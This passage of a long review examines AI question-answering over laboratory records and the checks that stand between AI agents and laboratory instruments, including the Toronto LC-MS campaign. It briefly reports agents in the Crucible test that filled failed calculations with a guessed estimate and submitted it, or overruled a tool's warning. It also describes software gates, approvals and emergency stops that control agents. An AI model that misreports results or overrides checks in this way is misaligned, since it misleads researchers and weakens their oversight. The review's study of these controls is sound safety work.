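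| Keyword, vector and graph search | 69.1% | 11.3% | 61.9% |
| Full system (all three, with corrective loop) | 70.3% | 8.7% | 64.1% |

The full system had the highest recall, but its lead of 6.4 points over keyword search could be due to chance. The 95% interval runs from −2.1 to 15.6 points, and none of the ten comparisons between versions was significant. If the difference stayed the same, the test would need about twice as many questions for the interval to exclude zero. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, because the calculation treats each question as independent and some are near-duplicates.

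The best version also depends on the measure. The full system had the highest recall, the corrective loop without the graph had the fewest unsupported claims, and the simple combination of keyword and vector search had the most answers judged correct. The supplement gives a different figure for the full system's correct answers, 69.4%, without explaining the difference.

Medium questions turned out to be harder than hard ones. The full system's recall was 77.9% on easy questions and 64.5% on medium ones. For hard questions, the paper gives both 72.6% and 62.6%. The first figure is probably right, because it reproduces the overall result:

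(15 × 77.9 + 24 × 64.5 + 10 × 72.6) / 49 = 70.3

The average would be 68.2% if the 62.6% figure were used. Medium questions also had the highest share of unsupported claims, 21.6%, compared with 3.4% for easy questions. Sainju and colleagues attribute this to evidence scattered over short logbook entries and work requests. When the search found only part of the evidence, the model filled the gaps with details that the records didn't support. Many real questions at a facility probably also depend on scattered records.

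### Removing one component at a time

To find out which components matter, the team removed or replaced them one by one on 19 questions, with extra weight on difficult ones:

| Change to the full system | Recall | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5% | 7.7% |
| Reranker replaced by a language-model scorer | 31.8% | 30.0% |
| No corrective loop | 57.9% | 7.1% |
| No knowledge graph | 58.1% | 8.2% |
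| Same search weights for every question | 61.0% | 9.5% |
| No self-critique | 64.9% | 11.4% |
| No conversion of dates such as "last week" | 57.9% | 6.9% |
| No added synonyms | 58.2% | 9.1% |
| No expansion of acronyms | 58.2% | 9.4% |
| Only one wording of the question | 61.8% | 10.0% |

Only replacing the reranker had a statistically reliable effect on recall, which fell by 32.8 points (95% interval: 19.1 to 47.4). The replacement was the scorer that often failed to produce a usable ranking, so the experiment shows how much a broken reranker can reduce recall. It doesn't measure the benefit of a working reranker over none.

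A separate test on 10,000 documents compared keyword search with and without the reranker, but two tables give different scores for search without it. The scores are mean reciprocal rank, which is 100% if a relevant passage always ranks first. Keyword search scored 86.9% with the reranker and either 62.1% or 82.1% without it, so the improvement is either about 25 points or about 5. The two tables may come from different samples. Two other working rerankers scored 83.3% and 84.7%, so the choice between good rerankers matters little. The paper reasonably advises other facilities to invest in reranking first, but they should measure the gain on their own records.

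Removing self-critique left recall almost unchanged, but unsupported claims rose from 7.7% to 11.4%. A test that measured only recall would have made this step look useless. The study used only 19 questions and gives no uncertainty range for the increase, but one lightweight check and rewrite seems worth keeping. According to the text, removing such lightweight steps adds 6 to 9 points of unsupported claims, but the largest increase in the table, apart from the reranker, is 3.7 points.

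The evidence is mixed on whether the corrective loop mainly improves faithfulness, as the paper concludes. On the full test, versions with the loop made fewer unsupported claims than the same versions without it. On the 19 questions, removing the loop slightly reduced unsupported claims but lowered recall.

The row for search weights also needs careful reading, because the text lists weights of 0.3 for vector search and 0.2 for the graph on factual questions, while the supplement's table has them reversed.

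### Ten answering models

The team then kept the search and the judge the same and tested ten answering models from four companies. It left out Claude models because Claude was the judge. Recall ranged from 58.1% to 70.3%, and the rate of unsupported claims ranged from 5.6% to 30.6%.

Gemma 4, an open-weight model with 31 billion parameters, made the fewest unsupported claims and had a recall of 62.3%. GPT-5.4 had the highest recall, 70.3%, with 8.7% unsupported claims. The largest open-weight models, with 400 to 675 billion parameters, made the most unsupported claims, about 30%. Over successive generations of OpenAI's models, the rate of unsupported claims fell from 22.8% to 10.3% and then to 8.7%.

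This makes sense if recall depends mostly on what the search finds, and unsupported claims depend mostly on how the model uses it. A laboratory that chooses a model by recall alone could pick one that adds many unsupported details. Gemma 4 is also small enough to run on a facility's own hardware, which helps if records can't leave the site.

The exact order of the models is less certain. When van Elburg and colleagues compared human questions with model-written ones, the best retrieval settings were mostly the same for both sets, but the best answering model often differed, and the order of the models was sometimes reversed. One likely reason is that model-written reference answers suit some models' style. At APS, GPT-5.4 had the highest recall on a test it had written. The count of unsupported claims doesn't use the reference answers, but van Elburg and colleagues found inconsistent rankings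 for faithfulness too. A gap as large as the one from 5.6% to 30.6% is probably real, but a difference of two or three points may not be.

### A good answer and a bad one

One question was which control-system settings must be zero after a two-dimensional scan at the 9-BM beamline, so that the scan doesn't hang. The system named both settings, 9bmc:scan1.AWAIT and 9bmc:scan2.AWAIT. It gave the required "NoWait" option, explained what happens otherwise and cited the right logbook entry. The answer included every vital fact and no unsupported claims. The question suits the system well because one entry contains the whole answer and the exact names are easy to find by keyword.

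Another question concerned the angle of a mirror that filters out unwanted X-rays. The system had to give the angle used in a test at 9-BM and compare it with the 4 milliradians (mrad) used in an experiment at a different beamline. It answered 7 mrad, a difference of 3 mrad. The reference answer is 6 mrad, a difference of 2 mrad.

Sainju and colleagues describe this answer as accurate, with an imprecise citation and no unsupported claims. But the angle it gives, 7 mrad, contradicts the reference answer. The system had cited a neighboring entry from the same series of tests, so it may have copied the angle correctly from the wrong test, which would make the answer faithful to its source but wrong. The reference answer could also be wrong, and someone would have to read both entries to find out.

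About 73% of the documents the system cited were in the reference evidence for the question. The other 27% weren't necessarily wrong, because the reference evidence contained only two or three passages per question, and another record might give the same fact. But a closely related entry can have a different value, as the mirror question shows. The answers cited only 57–66% of the reference documents.

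The paper's discussion of other examples is hard to check because four of them have numbers that belong to different questions in the published list. One example is a summary of two months of work on spin tracking, in which the system included only 25% of the vital facts but made few unsupported claims. In the list, the question with that number is about light monitors. The discussion may describe an earlier version of the test.

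### What the team has yet to test

Nobody has yet checked the test against human judgment. Models wrote the questions, the reference answers and the lists of vital facts, and other models graded the results. The team plans to have at least two APS experts review a sample of the questions and vital facts.

Testing on questions from staff would also help. One aim of the paper is to find out how results on model-written questions carry over to real ones, but it reports no scores for real ones. A larger question set seems to exist, since *APS-RAG*, a conference abstract by Sainju, Shang and colleagues (2026), mentions a 100-question test, and a table caption in the July paper refers to two sets of 50.

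The study also doesn't measure how much answers vary between runs. The team repeated the scoring three times using the same stored answers. A full evaluation of the five versions already takes about 5,000 model calls, so the team kept the test to 50 questions. The main scores don't cover the tools that read live machine data, which staff can already use to ask about the machine's current state.

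## Checks between an answer and a laboratory action

*An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake* (Mukherjee, 2026) describes an AI chemistry agent with a routine question about whether a certain molecule had a known hepatobiliary side effect, meaning one that affects the liver, gallbladder or bile ducts. The agent made a small error and kept going. The worry for drug companies is that a wrong answer then becomes the basis for the next decision.

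Chemistry agents often work in chains of steps, where an early error can carry through to the final answer. *Masked Diffusion Language Agents for Tool-Integrated Chemical Reasoning* (2026) gives an example in which an agent has to look up a compound's number in the database PubChem, use the number to get the molecular formula, and calculate how much of the mass comes from one element. If the lookup returns the number of a different compound, the percentage will be wrong even if the later steps work perfectly. The agent in the paper instead keeps repeating the lookup and never reaches the calculation, which is a safer failure because nobody gets a wrong percentage to act on.

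A pre-action check is a test that a request must pass before it changes anything in the laboratory. The check has to be able to stop the request, because agents sometimes overrule a warning. *Crucible* (2026), a November test of agents on chemistry research tasks, describes two such cases:

- DeepSeek-V4-Pro planned eight calculations to compare the energies of two shapes of a molecule, and the software rejected four of them. The agent recognized that the remaining results weren't enough, but it filled the gap with an estimate and submitted 4.50 kcal/mol, twice the reference value.
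- Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had to identify an unknown compound. A tool reported that its favorite candidate had the wrong molecular formula. The agent still ranked that candidate first, above one with the correct formula.

In a laboratory, software outside the agent should therefore refuse the request when a check fails.

### Seven checks on the kanamycin answer

Suppose the agent has answered 1.25 mL based on the old 10 mg/mL entry, and the laboratory lets it send the request to a pipetting robot. But the robot's bottle holds the new 50 mg/mL stock.

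| What the check tests | Question | Result for 1.25 mL |
|---|---|---|
| Source and version | Does the concentration belong to this bottle? | fails, if the bottle's own record gives 50 mg/mL |
| Units and arithmetic | Does (50 × 250) / 10,000 equal 1.25? | passes |
| Allowed ranges | Is the stock between 10 and 50 mg/mL, and can the robot dispense 1.25 mL? | passes |
| Protocol structure | Does every step name a liquid, a volume and a container, in a workable order? | passes |
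| Instrument state | Is the robot free, with clean tips and enough liquid? | passes |
| Chemical hazard | Is this combination or amount known to be dangerous? | probably passes |
| Authority to act | Has a person approved this kind of request? | passes |

Only the source check catches the old value. The arithmetic check uses the concentration the agent supplied, so the old value passes, and a claim-checker that compared the answer with its citation would pass it for the same reason.

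In the simplest source check, the agent's request names the bottle but leaves out the concentration. Software then looks up the concentration in the inventory, calculates that 1.25 mL would give five times the target, and refuses the request. If the colleague who made the new batch never added it to the inventory, the lookup may return the old batch's 10 mg/mL, and the software will approve the request. A barcode on the bottle helps because the new bottle's code has no record, so the software can stop until somebody creates one.

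The arithmetic and range checks catch other kanamycin errors, such as a wrong unit or a dropped zero.

The survey *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) lists unit errors, unavailable reagents and unsafe protocols among the ways chemistry workflows fail. No single check covers all of these. A unit check does not test whether reagents are in stock, and an inventory check can confirm that two chemicals are available without testing whether they are safe to mix.

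Software should check sources, units and ranges before it asks a person for approval, so that nobody spends time on a request already known to be wrong. It should check the instrument's state again just before the action, since somebody else may have started using it while the request was waiting for approval.

### The Toronto campaign

In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) at the University of Toronto applied many of these checks to a real instrument. They connected an agent running on Claude Opus 5 to an LC-MS instrument, which separates the components of a sample and measures their masses. The agent had to find out which oxidant produces the largest amount of an organic dye from the starting material p-toluidine. It proposed a set of 28 small samples, with six oxidant systems at four strengths each and four controls. Chemists reviewed the set, and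 people prepared the samples by hand.

The agent chose which sample to measure next, submitted it, interpreted the result and decided whether to repeat it. It couldn't command the instrument directly. Before the campaign, the agent drafted a set of limits, and a researcher approved them once. The limits covered the objective, the measure of success, the instrument method, the injection volume, the maximum number of injections and the samples the agent could use. The researcher also had to turn on a separate switch before the agent could act. After that, individual injections needed no approval.

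Each request then went through four stages of ordinary software:

1. The program that runs the agent checked the emergency stop, the switch, the campaign's limits and the instrument method.
2. The records service confirmed that the sample existed and belonged to the researcher's project, then created a record for the measurement.
3. A service on the instrument's computer reserved the instrument and checked the list of approved methods, the space in the queue and the instrument's state.
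4. The software polled the instrument immediately after submission to catch runs that failed to start.

The agent made 465 tool calls in the campaign's main room, the shared workspace where it and the researchers worked. The software refused or deferred 12 of them:

| Reason | Requests | What the software prevented |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher hadn't yet allowed the agent to act | 1 | an unauthorized injection |
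| The campaign already existed | 2 | a second set of limits for one experiment |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 | competing submissions |
| The agent repeated an identical request | 3 | an endless loop of resubmissions |
| The sample was already in the queue | 3 | spending the budget twice on one sample |
| The queue was full | 1 | more than 20 queued runs |

Every refusal came with an error message that gave the reason, and the agent adjusted. For example, when the switch was off, the agent posted its request in the project room for the researcher to review.

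Requests to measure a sample were refused at a higher rate than the overall 12 in 465 calls. They account for 10 of the 12 refusals, and the agent completed only 31 injections, whereas many of the 465 calls only read or analyzed data. All 12 refusals came in the first 52 minutes. During the longest period without a message from the researcher, 8 hours and 27 minutes, the agent submitted 13 samples and analyzed 16 results. The log therefore provides little evidence about how the checks perform when nobody is supervising.

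All the refusals concerned permissions or scheduling. The agent never submitted a run with an unapproved method or exceeded its budget, so the campaign didn't test whether the software would have stopped it from doing either. After the researchers exported the log, the instrument service refused one more request because somebody was operating the instrument through the manufacturer's software.

Checks supported the agent's chemical results. The agent got usable data from 26 of the 28 samples and flagged the other two as possible failed transfers. It ranked potassium permanganate far ahead of the other oxidants, and a separate analysis in the manufacturer's software supported this. Three of the other oxidant systems reached only about 7–8% of the best result and were too close together to rank. Three chemists reviewed the agent's identification of the dye, and the team confirmed it by comparison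 with a sample of the dye they had made.

### Choosing measurements within a limit

Because the researcher eventually asked for every sample, the campaign couldn't show how well the agent chooses when injections are scarce. Liu and colleagues therefore ran 23 simulated campaigns with the same agent and checks. A program replaced the instrument and returned the stored measurement of whichever sample the agent picked.

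| Maximum injections | Campaigns | Campaigns that found the best sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 8 or more | 14 | 14 |

The agent typically measured the best sample at about its seventh injection, while a random order would reach it at injection 14.5 on average. Random order is a weak baseline, because a chemist or a standard optimization program would also use the fact that the samples came in rows of increasing strength. The study didn't test either.

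The limit also changed how the agent searched. When the limit allowed enough injections for all 28 samples, the agent worked through the plate in order and did not reach the best one until injection 21. This was a single run, but it suggests that a researcher who sets a generous limit to be safe may get a slower search.

These simulations included a check on the measurements themselves. Every sample contained a known amount of a reference chemical. Under its instructions, the agent was to treat an injection as invalid if the reference signal was too weak, retry once, and exclude the sample if it failed again. Because such a check depends on what was physically in the sample, it can reveal a failed transfer even if every written record is in order.

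### Gaps in the Toronto checks

About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every sample to be measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went directly into the campaign's record, outside the approval step. The change was legitimate, and the campaign stayed within the new limit, but the software enforces whatever number is in the record, so the check's reliability depends on how well changes to that record are controlled. An amendment form that requires a new approval and logs who gave it would fix this.

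The team never used the emergency stop during the campaign. It is designed to block new requests and pause the agent until a person releases it, but to let an injection that is already running finish. That is reasonable for a seven-minute LC-MS run but would be much less so for a heater. The team also hasn't tested a campaign in which a predefined warning sign pauses the work until a person decides what to do. The team's simulated instrument seems a good place to test both the emergency stop and this pause before anyone depends on them.

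The software doesn't check for chemical hazards either. It tests whether a request stays within the approved limits, and a dangerous experiment can stay within them. In this campaign, chemists had reviewed the design and people had mixed the samples, so the agent's decisions triggered only measurements. Liu and colleagues want the agent to choose the next reaction as well, which would make the lack of a hazard check much more serious.

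Approving limits once also means that any error in them repeats. Suppose a researcher approves a plan to prepare 20 flasks of medium, and the plan wrongly gives the kanamycin stock as 10 mg/mL. The software would then enforce the wrong stock concentration for every flask. The source check therefore has to run before the approval, and again whenever somebody changes the bottle.

### Permission to measure and skill in interpreting

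A different November study, *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (Cai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), suggests that requiring approval for instrument commands checks the part of the work that agents already do fairly well. The study turned 37 real measurement tasks from condensed-matter physics into simulated instruments that mostly replay recorded data. One task was to scan the surface of a crystal, count its atomic steps and measure their height. Ten combinations of model and software attempted every task five times, making 1,850 runs. Language models graded the results.

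The agents met 70–83% of the criteria for measurement, such as finding the instruments and setting up a scan, but only 28–46% of the criteria for analysis, such as choosing the right formula and extracting the right value. Errors in quantitative analysis accounted for about 36% of the unmet criteria, and errors in operating instruments for about 1.5%.

The researchers then gave the agents clean, complete data and asked only for the analysis:

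| Model | Analysis criteria met in the full task | Analysis criteria met with clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 79% |
| GPT-5.3-codex (extra-high effort) | 44% | 81% |

The full session may have harmed the analysis because it was long and full of tool messages, or because the agents had collected worse data. This comparison can't separate the two explanations. The grading also differed slightly, because one of its two stages was unnecessary without a measurement session.

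Cai and colleagues provide three levels of permission for use on real instruments. An agent can only read data, make changes that a researcher approves one by one in a dialog box, or act with automatic approval. The tests used automatic approval to run unattended, so they don't show how well the dialog box works. The tests also left out drift and other effects of real hardware. The researchers exclude risky operations, such as changing the temperature of a cryostat, because those need physical safety interlocks as well as consent.

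A dialog box shows the researcher a command, such as setting a voltage. If the agent chose that voltage because it misread the previous scan, the command can still be well within the permitted range. The researcher would have a chance to notice the error if the dialog box also showed the scan and the value the agent took from it.

### Well-formed protocols with wrong assumptions

The Experiment Orchestration System (EOS), developed at the University of North Carolina, checks whole procedures before they run. In *From Prompts to Protocols*, Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz (2026) added an agent that turns a plain-language request into linked laboratory tasks. A validator then checks that the devices exist, that the dependencies between tasks allow a possible order, and that values have suitable units and ranges. It returns all the errors at once, and the agent corrects them and tries again.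 A person must also explicitly approve any action that would change the state of the laboratory.

The tests used simulated laboratories. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent wrote a correct protocol on the first attempt in 63 of 65 color-mixing trials. In one failure, a Python file was missing code, which the validator doesn't cover. In the other, the protocol mixed colors without first fetching a beaker.

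The validator contributed little to this success. In the 35 trials of the main color-mixing task, it prompted an average of 0.1 corrections per trial. The agent needed more help with a 15-task crystallization procedure, for which Claude Opus 4.6 averaged one correction.

Most of the remaining errors came from assumptions that the validator can't test. The crystallization procedure was supposed to optimize yield, purity and the removal of impurities, but the agent's first version optimized only yield and varied a shaking speed that should have stayed constant. Such a plan has the right form, and a laboratory could follow it for days before someone noticed that the crystals were impure.

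In another test, the agent had to weigh a vial and ignore irrelevant devices. Angelopoulos and colleagues count all ten of its protocols as correct, but they also report that the agent assumed the balance didn't need zeroing. If an empty balance shows 2 mg, every vial will appear 2 mg too heavy, and no check of units or ranges will detect the error. A laboratory could add a rule that every weighing task must follow a zeroing task, but only if someone anticipates the error.

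The agent did better when it had a tool for asking questions. Before writing the protocol, it asked the scientist what to optimize, which the request hadn't specified. The researchers also suggest generating several protocols and comparing them, since differences would point to details that the request left open. The comparison wouldn't expose an assumption that every protocol shared.

Chemical structures can also be well-formed but wrong. *From Answers to States* (2026) describes a case in which Qwen3.5-Plus had to replace a fluorine atom in a molecule with a small ring. It wrote the result in SMILES, a notation that describes a molecule as a line of text and uses matching numbers to show which atoms join to close a ring. The model gave the new ring a number that the molecule was already using elsewhere. Software could still read the text, but it counted nine rings where the model had claimed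 seven. The error was detectable because the model had stated a ring count that software could check. Similarly, if an agent had to include the expected final volume and concentration in a request to a robot, software could recalculate both from the steps.

### Self-correction in AutoLabs

Some systems have the agent look for its own errors. *AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that writes procedures for a liquid-handling robot. The model's instructions include the robot's limits, but the researchers acknowledge that this can't guarantee the model will follow them. An ordinary program translates the finished steps into a file for the robot, and a person has to verify the steps before the robot runs them.

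The team tested 20 versions of the system on five experiments, ten times each, using GPT-4o and o3-mini, which are far weaker than current models. It compared the procedures with ones written by experts. Two measures matter here. The step score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when steps are missing or superfluous. The amount error is

error = √(average of (planned amount − correct amount)²) / (largest correct amount − smallest correct amount)

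The best version had an amount error of about 0.03, but a plan with that score can still contain a large mistake. For example, if a plan has 100 amounts between 0 and 1,000 µL, with 99 exactly right and one wrong by 300 µL, the error is √(300² / 100) / 1,000 = 0.03. A laboratory would also need to know the largest single error.

The researchers tried two kinds of self-check:

- **Guided checks** asked the model about one common type of error at a time, such as whether the procedure used the right vials. These improved the step score.
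- **Unguided checks** gave the model the instructions, the whole conversation and the procedure, and asked it to find any errors, in up to five rounds. These cut the amount error by 37% in the simplest system and by more than half in the others. They also lowered the step score, mostly by splitting one addition of water into several.

The unguided checks always used a reasoning model, even when GPT-4o had written the procedure, so some of the improvement probably came from checking with a stronger model.

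In one experiment, a required chemical was available only as a 1% solution, and GPT-4o treated the solution as if it were pure. To get 0.2% of the chemical in 500 µL, the robot should add 100 µL of the solution. A plan that treats the solution as pure adds 1 µL, a hundredth of the right amount. The reasoning model handled this correctly.

The team also gave the system retrieved procedures from three similar experiments that people had already validated. This helped one version and harmed another:

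| Version | Change in step score | Change in amount error |
|---|---|---|
| No calculation tools or self-checks | +0.044 | about none |
| Calculation tools and guided self-checks | −0.024 | +0.028 (worse) |

The increase in amount error is nearly as large as the best version's total error. Panapitiya and colleagues suggest that the retrieved text sometimes added irrelevant or conflicting instructions. A procedure that is correct for one experiment can contain the wrong temperature or concentration for the next. Each value that the agent takes from a document therefore still needs to be checked, even if the document has been approved.

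The procedures also omitted steps that the request had left implicit. About half of the required cooling steps were missing when the description didn't mention cooling the samples to 25 °C at the end, but almost none were missing when it did. Whenever the agent asked a question during these tests, it received an automatic reply to use its best judgment, so a real user could have prevented some of the omissions. However, the expert who worked with the system also overlooked some missing stirring commands.

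### Fixed tools, schemas and hazard checks

Several other designs limit what a model's output can do. Liu and colleagues briefly describe them as partial solutions to the problem their own system addresses, but do not compare test results.

Schema-gated execution, proposed by Strickland and colleagues, lets the agent discuss an experiment freely, but the laboratory software runs only requests that match a formal schema. This would stop a vague instruction such as "add the usual amount of kanamycin", but a complete request with the old concentration would still pass.

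Adamidis and colleagues describe deterministic tool mediation, in which fixed programs control how a model's output reaches scientific services. For a dilution, a program would do the arithmetic and give the same answer every time. That answer can still be wrong if the model enters the wrong input, as happened in a test of AutoLabs. The system had a tool that calculates the strength of a solution from its name, and the agent entered "ammonia" instead of "28% ammonia". Without the percentage, the tool calculated the wrong strength. A stricter tool would have rejected the name and required a percentage.

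Safe-SDL sets safety boundaries and control mechanisms for a whole automated laboratory. Liu and colleagues cite it among work on human oversight, interlocks and records of what an agent did. An interlock is useful because it doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning. For example, an interlock that limits a heater to 80 °C works even if the agent has misread the procedure.

The Toronto team proposes having El Agente Seguro, a chemical safety agent, assess hazards before a researcher approves a campaign. This would fill the clearest gap in their system, but a hazard check needs correct inputs. If a conversion error has turned 30% hydrogen peroxide into 3%, the safety agent would assess a much weaker solution than the one in the bottle. It should get the identity and concentration of each chemical from the inventory, not from the request it is checking.

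### Delay, false refusals and shared errors

Ordinary software can check a unit or a queue almost instantly, so most of the delay comes from models and people. In the simulated Toronto campaigns with 8 to 24 injections, the agent spent 10 to 24 minutes reasoning per campaign. Each injection took 15 minutes to measure, so even the shortest of these campaigns took about two hours, and the reasoning added little. The reasoning time would matter more for an instrument that takes 30 seconds per sample. AutoLabs' self-checks significantly increased the amount of text the models had to process, and therefore the cost.

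Approval takes up people's attention. EOS requests approval before every change, while the Toronto system requests it once per campaign, so its agent could work for more than eight hours without a message. Approving every action seems sensible for a new or dangerous procedure. For routine measurements, a person who has to click "approve" 30 times may stop reading the requests.

Checks also refuse some correct requests. Suppose that each of seven checks wrongly refuses 1% of them, independently of the others. The chance that a correct request meets at least one false refusal is

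1 − 0.99⁷ = 0.068

This means one or two false refusals in a campaign of 20 injections. They do little harm if the message explains the problem and somebody is there to fix it, but at night they could leave an instrument idle until morning. Liu and colleagues don't report whether any of their 12 refusals were mistaken. For example, a rule against identical requests could block a legitimate repeat of a failed measurement, although their system did allow repeats of three samples. Laboratories should record the reason for each refusal and whether it was right, since staff will look for ways to avoid a check that is often wrong.

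More checks help only if they don't share the agent's error. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of wrong stock concentrations. If their misses are independent, only 1% get past both. If both read the concentration from the same old notebook entry, they miss the same cases, and 10% still get through. AutoLabs' unguided self-checks have this weakness because the model rereads the conversation that produced the procedure. If the user or an old record supplied a wrong concentration in that conversation, the check uses it too.

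For the kanamycin request, scanning the bottle's barcode is therefore more useful than having a second model read the notebook. The barcode can also be wrong, for instance if somebody refilled an old bottle with the new stock, so a laboratory that allows refilling would need to relabel the bottle each time.

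## Human review and the rules for regulated laboratories

When software can't verify an answer, laboratories usually leave the decision to a person. That works only if the person checks the evidence and the error is visible there. People who use AI tools for search and writing open few of the sources, and even a careful reviewer can miss an error that is visible only when many answers are compared.

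### How often people open the sources

The lowest figures for source checking come from web search. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analyzed the browsing of a panel of Google users. About 18% of their searches produced an AI Overview, a generated summary with links to its sources. Users clicked one of those sources in 1% of visits to those pages. They also clicked ordinary search results less often, in 8% of visits compared with 15% on pages without a summary. The study was observational, so the summaries may not have caused the difference. A technician about to restart a machine probably checks sources more often than someone doing a casual web search.

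Chat assistants did better in the user study reported in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), with ChatGPT highest at about 22% for hovering over a reference and 12% for clicking one. Participants stayed satisfied even with systems with less accurate references, such as Qwen, and often agreed with an answer without looking at any reference. They hovered more than they clicked, which is a good reason to show the source text in a pop-up, as Bayer's PRINCE does.

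People who need sources for their work also check few of them. In *Seeing to Think?* (2026), participants wrote essays with an AI assistant that showed them about 26 citations. One version hid the source text behind small badges, and its users clicked badges about four times on average.

Citations can raise trust even if nobody reads them. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) describes an experiment in which a chatbot's answers came with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and some random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. This advantage disappeared when people checked the random citations. Those answers got an average trust rating of 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

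People who checked also trusted the answers less in general, but they may have checked because they already had doubts. A random citation is easy to recognize as irrelevant, but the old kanamycin entry is relevant and supports the 1.25 mL answer. Opening it would probably make a researcher more confident in the wrong volume.

None of these experiments took place in a laboratory, and they don't show how checking changes as the number of answers grows.

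### Reviewing many answers

Checking answers takes time. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) compares two tools for asking questions about research papers. One participant using the simpler tool spent 47 seconds reading an answer, opening a source and asking a follow-up question. If every claim took that long, a ten-claim answer would take about eight minutes. At the Advanced Photon Source, where staff asked about eight questions a day, checking every claim would take about an hour a day. A facility with ten times as many questions would need more than one full-time reviewer.

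Some errors can't be seen in any single answer. Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, gives an example in *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (Pharmaceutical Online, 2026). A drug company used an AI tool to rate the risk of deviations, which are departures from approved procedures. Each rating looked reasonable, and the quality team approved them all. Months later, a review that grouped the ratings by site showed that the tool had rated every deviation at one site as medium or low. The tool had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. The tool gave low ratings when it didn't find words such as "sterile". Some of those deviations should have been rated high risk.

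This is one consultant's account of an unnamed client, but the remedy takes little work. A laboratory could list its accepted answers once a month, grouped by source, instrument and topic. If 20 accepted answers about kanamycin all cite the same old entry, somebody will probably ask whether that stock still exists.

In automated laboratories, people often learn of a problem only when a machine stops. Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, describes the A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots work through the night. If a rack jams or a sample spills, the work halts and a graduate student gets an email and a chat message. The student can then check the cameras and try to fix the problem remotely. A wrong interpretation of a result doesn't stop the machines, so it doesn't trigger an alert. One of the laboratory's early papers, which reported dozens of new materials,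 needed a correction after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims.

### Wrong advice in a laboratory trial

A trial with 153 novices gives some idea of what happens when people can't judge the advice they get. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned participants to use either language models or only the internet for a series of biology tasks in a real laboratory from June to August 2025. In the language model group, 5.2% finished the whole series, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

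One explanation was that novices lacked hands-on skill, which no chatbot could supply. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), from the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the research institute RAND, looked for another. They reread the participants' conversations and notebooks, beginning with the choice of the right materials for one task, a step that people could do entirely at a computer.

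The original analysis had counted 56 of 60 participants in the language-model group as choosing correctly. But many had requested several materials, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. The notebooks gave a different picture:

| Stage | Participants |
|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
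| Succeeded at the task | 12 |

Twenty-seven people (45%) had used the wrong materials. Of the 29 who could have succeeded, 12 (41%) did. The original count would have given 12 out of 56, or 21%, which makes the novices seem much less skilled with their hands than they were.

These rates measure what participants did, not how often the advice was wrong. A participant might have ignored good advice or chosen without asking. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude from the conversations that the mid-2025 models frequently gave incorrect advice and handled badly written questions much worse than 2026 models do. The newer models gave more accurate advice and no longer made several of the consequential mistakes.

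The participants asked general-purpose models without laboratory records, so the trial can't show how often a record-based agent would mislead its users. It does show that novices may carry a planning error into their lab work. Such errors are also laborious to find afterward. In METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), a researcher who worked on the trial asks how anyone is supposed to go through hundreds of pages to notice where the models gave wrong advice.

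Newer models still fail often at planning whole experiments. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of experimental design in molecular biology, GPT-6 Astra scored highest overall, at 30.6%. It passed 27.0% of the protocol-writing tasks. With ten attempts at each, it solved 36 of the 50 at least once, but a user would still have to recognize which attempt was right. The failures often came from flaws in the design, such as an omitted control (the comparison sample that shows whether a result is real), and seldom from missing basic knowledge. The paper concludes that these systems are convincing enough to mislead the users most likely to rely on them. That fits the trial, since a novice who doesn't know that a control is necessary won't notice its absence.

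### An agent that checks the researcher

AI agents can also check people's work. *Multimodal AI agents for capturing and sharing proteomics laboratory practice* (Skowronek, Nawalgaria and Mann, 2025) describes an agent that compares a video of a researcher at work with the written protocol and lists any departures. Proteomics is the large-scale study of proteins. The agent ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 models, and one of the three researchers who built it works at Google.

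To test it, a scientist made 70 deliberate mistakes across 28 recorded experiments with 421 steps. The agent found 74% of the mistakes, and 41% of its warnings were right. The number of warnings follows from these two rates:

- mistakes found: 0.74 × 70 ≈ 52
- all warnings: 52 / 0.41 ≈ 127
- false alarms: 127 − 52 = 75

It was much better at some kinds of mistake than others. The kanamycin examples here are hypothetical:

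| Kind of mistake | Example | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted step | never adding the kanamycin | 91% |
| Error in carrying out a step | adding 1.25 mL instead of 0.25 mL | 53% |
| Steps in the wrong order | adding kanamycin before the hot medium has cooled | 38% |

The software looked at one video frame per second, so it could miss quick actions such as a mouse click. These actions caused most of the false alarms. The agent also had trouble telling similar instruments apart and seeing which well of a plate somebody had used.

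Skowronek and colleagues argue that false alarms are better than missed errors. That is reasonable for training, but real experiments contain far fewer mistakes than those in the study. The agent raised false alarms on about 21% of the 351 correct steps. At that rate, a 15-step experiment with one mistake would produce about three false alarms, and the agent would have a 74% chance of catching the mistake, so only about one warning in five would be right. The laboratory could reduce false alarms by showing only warnings about omitted steps, which the agent detects best, though its false-alarm rate for those might be different.

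Each report took the agent just over two minutes and cost less than a dollar. The agent worked from finished recordings, so it could only prevent mistakes from being repeated. Real-time guidance is a goal for later versions. The team tested the agent only in the laboratory where they developed it. Newer models would probably do better.

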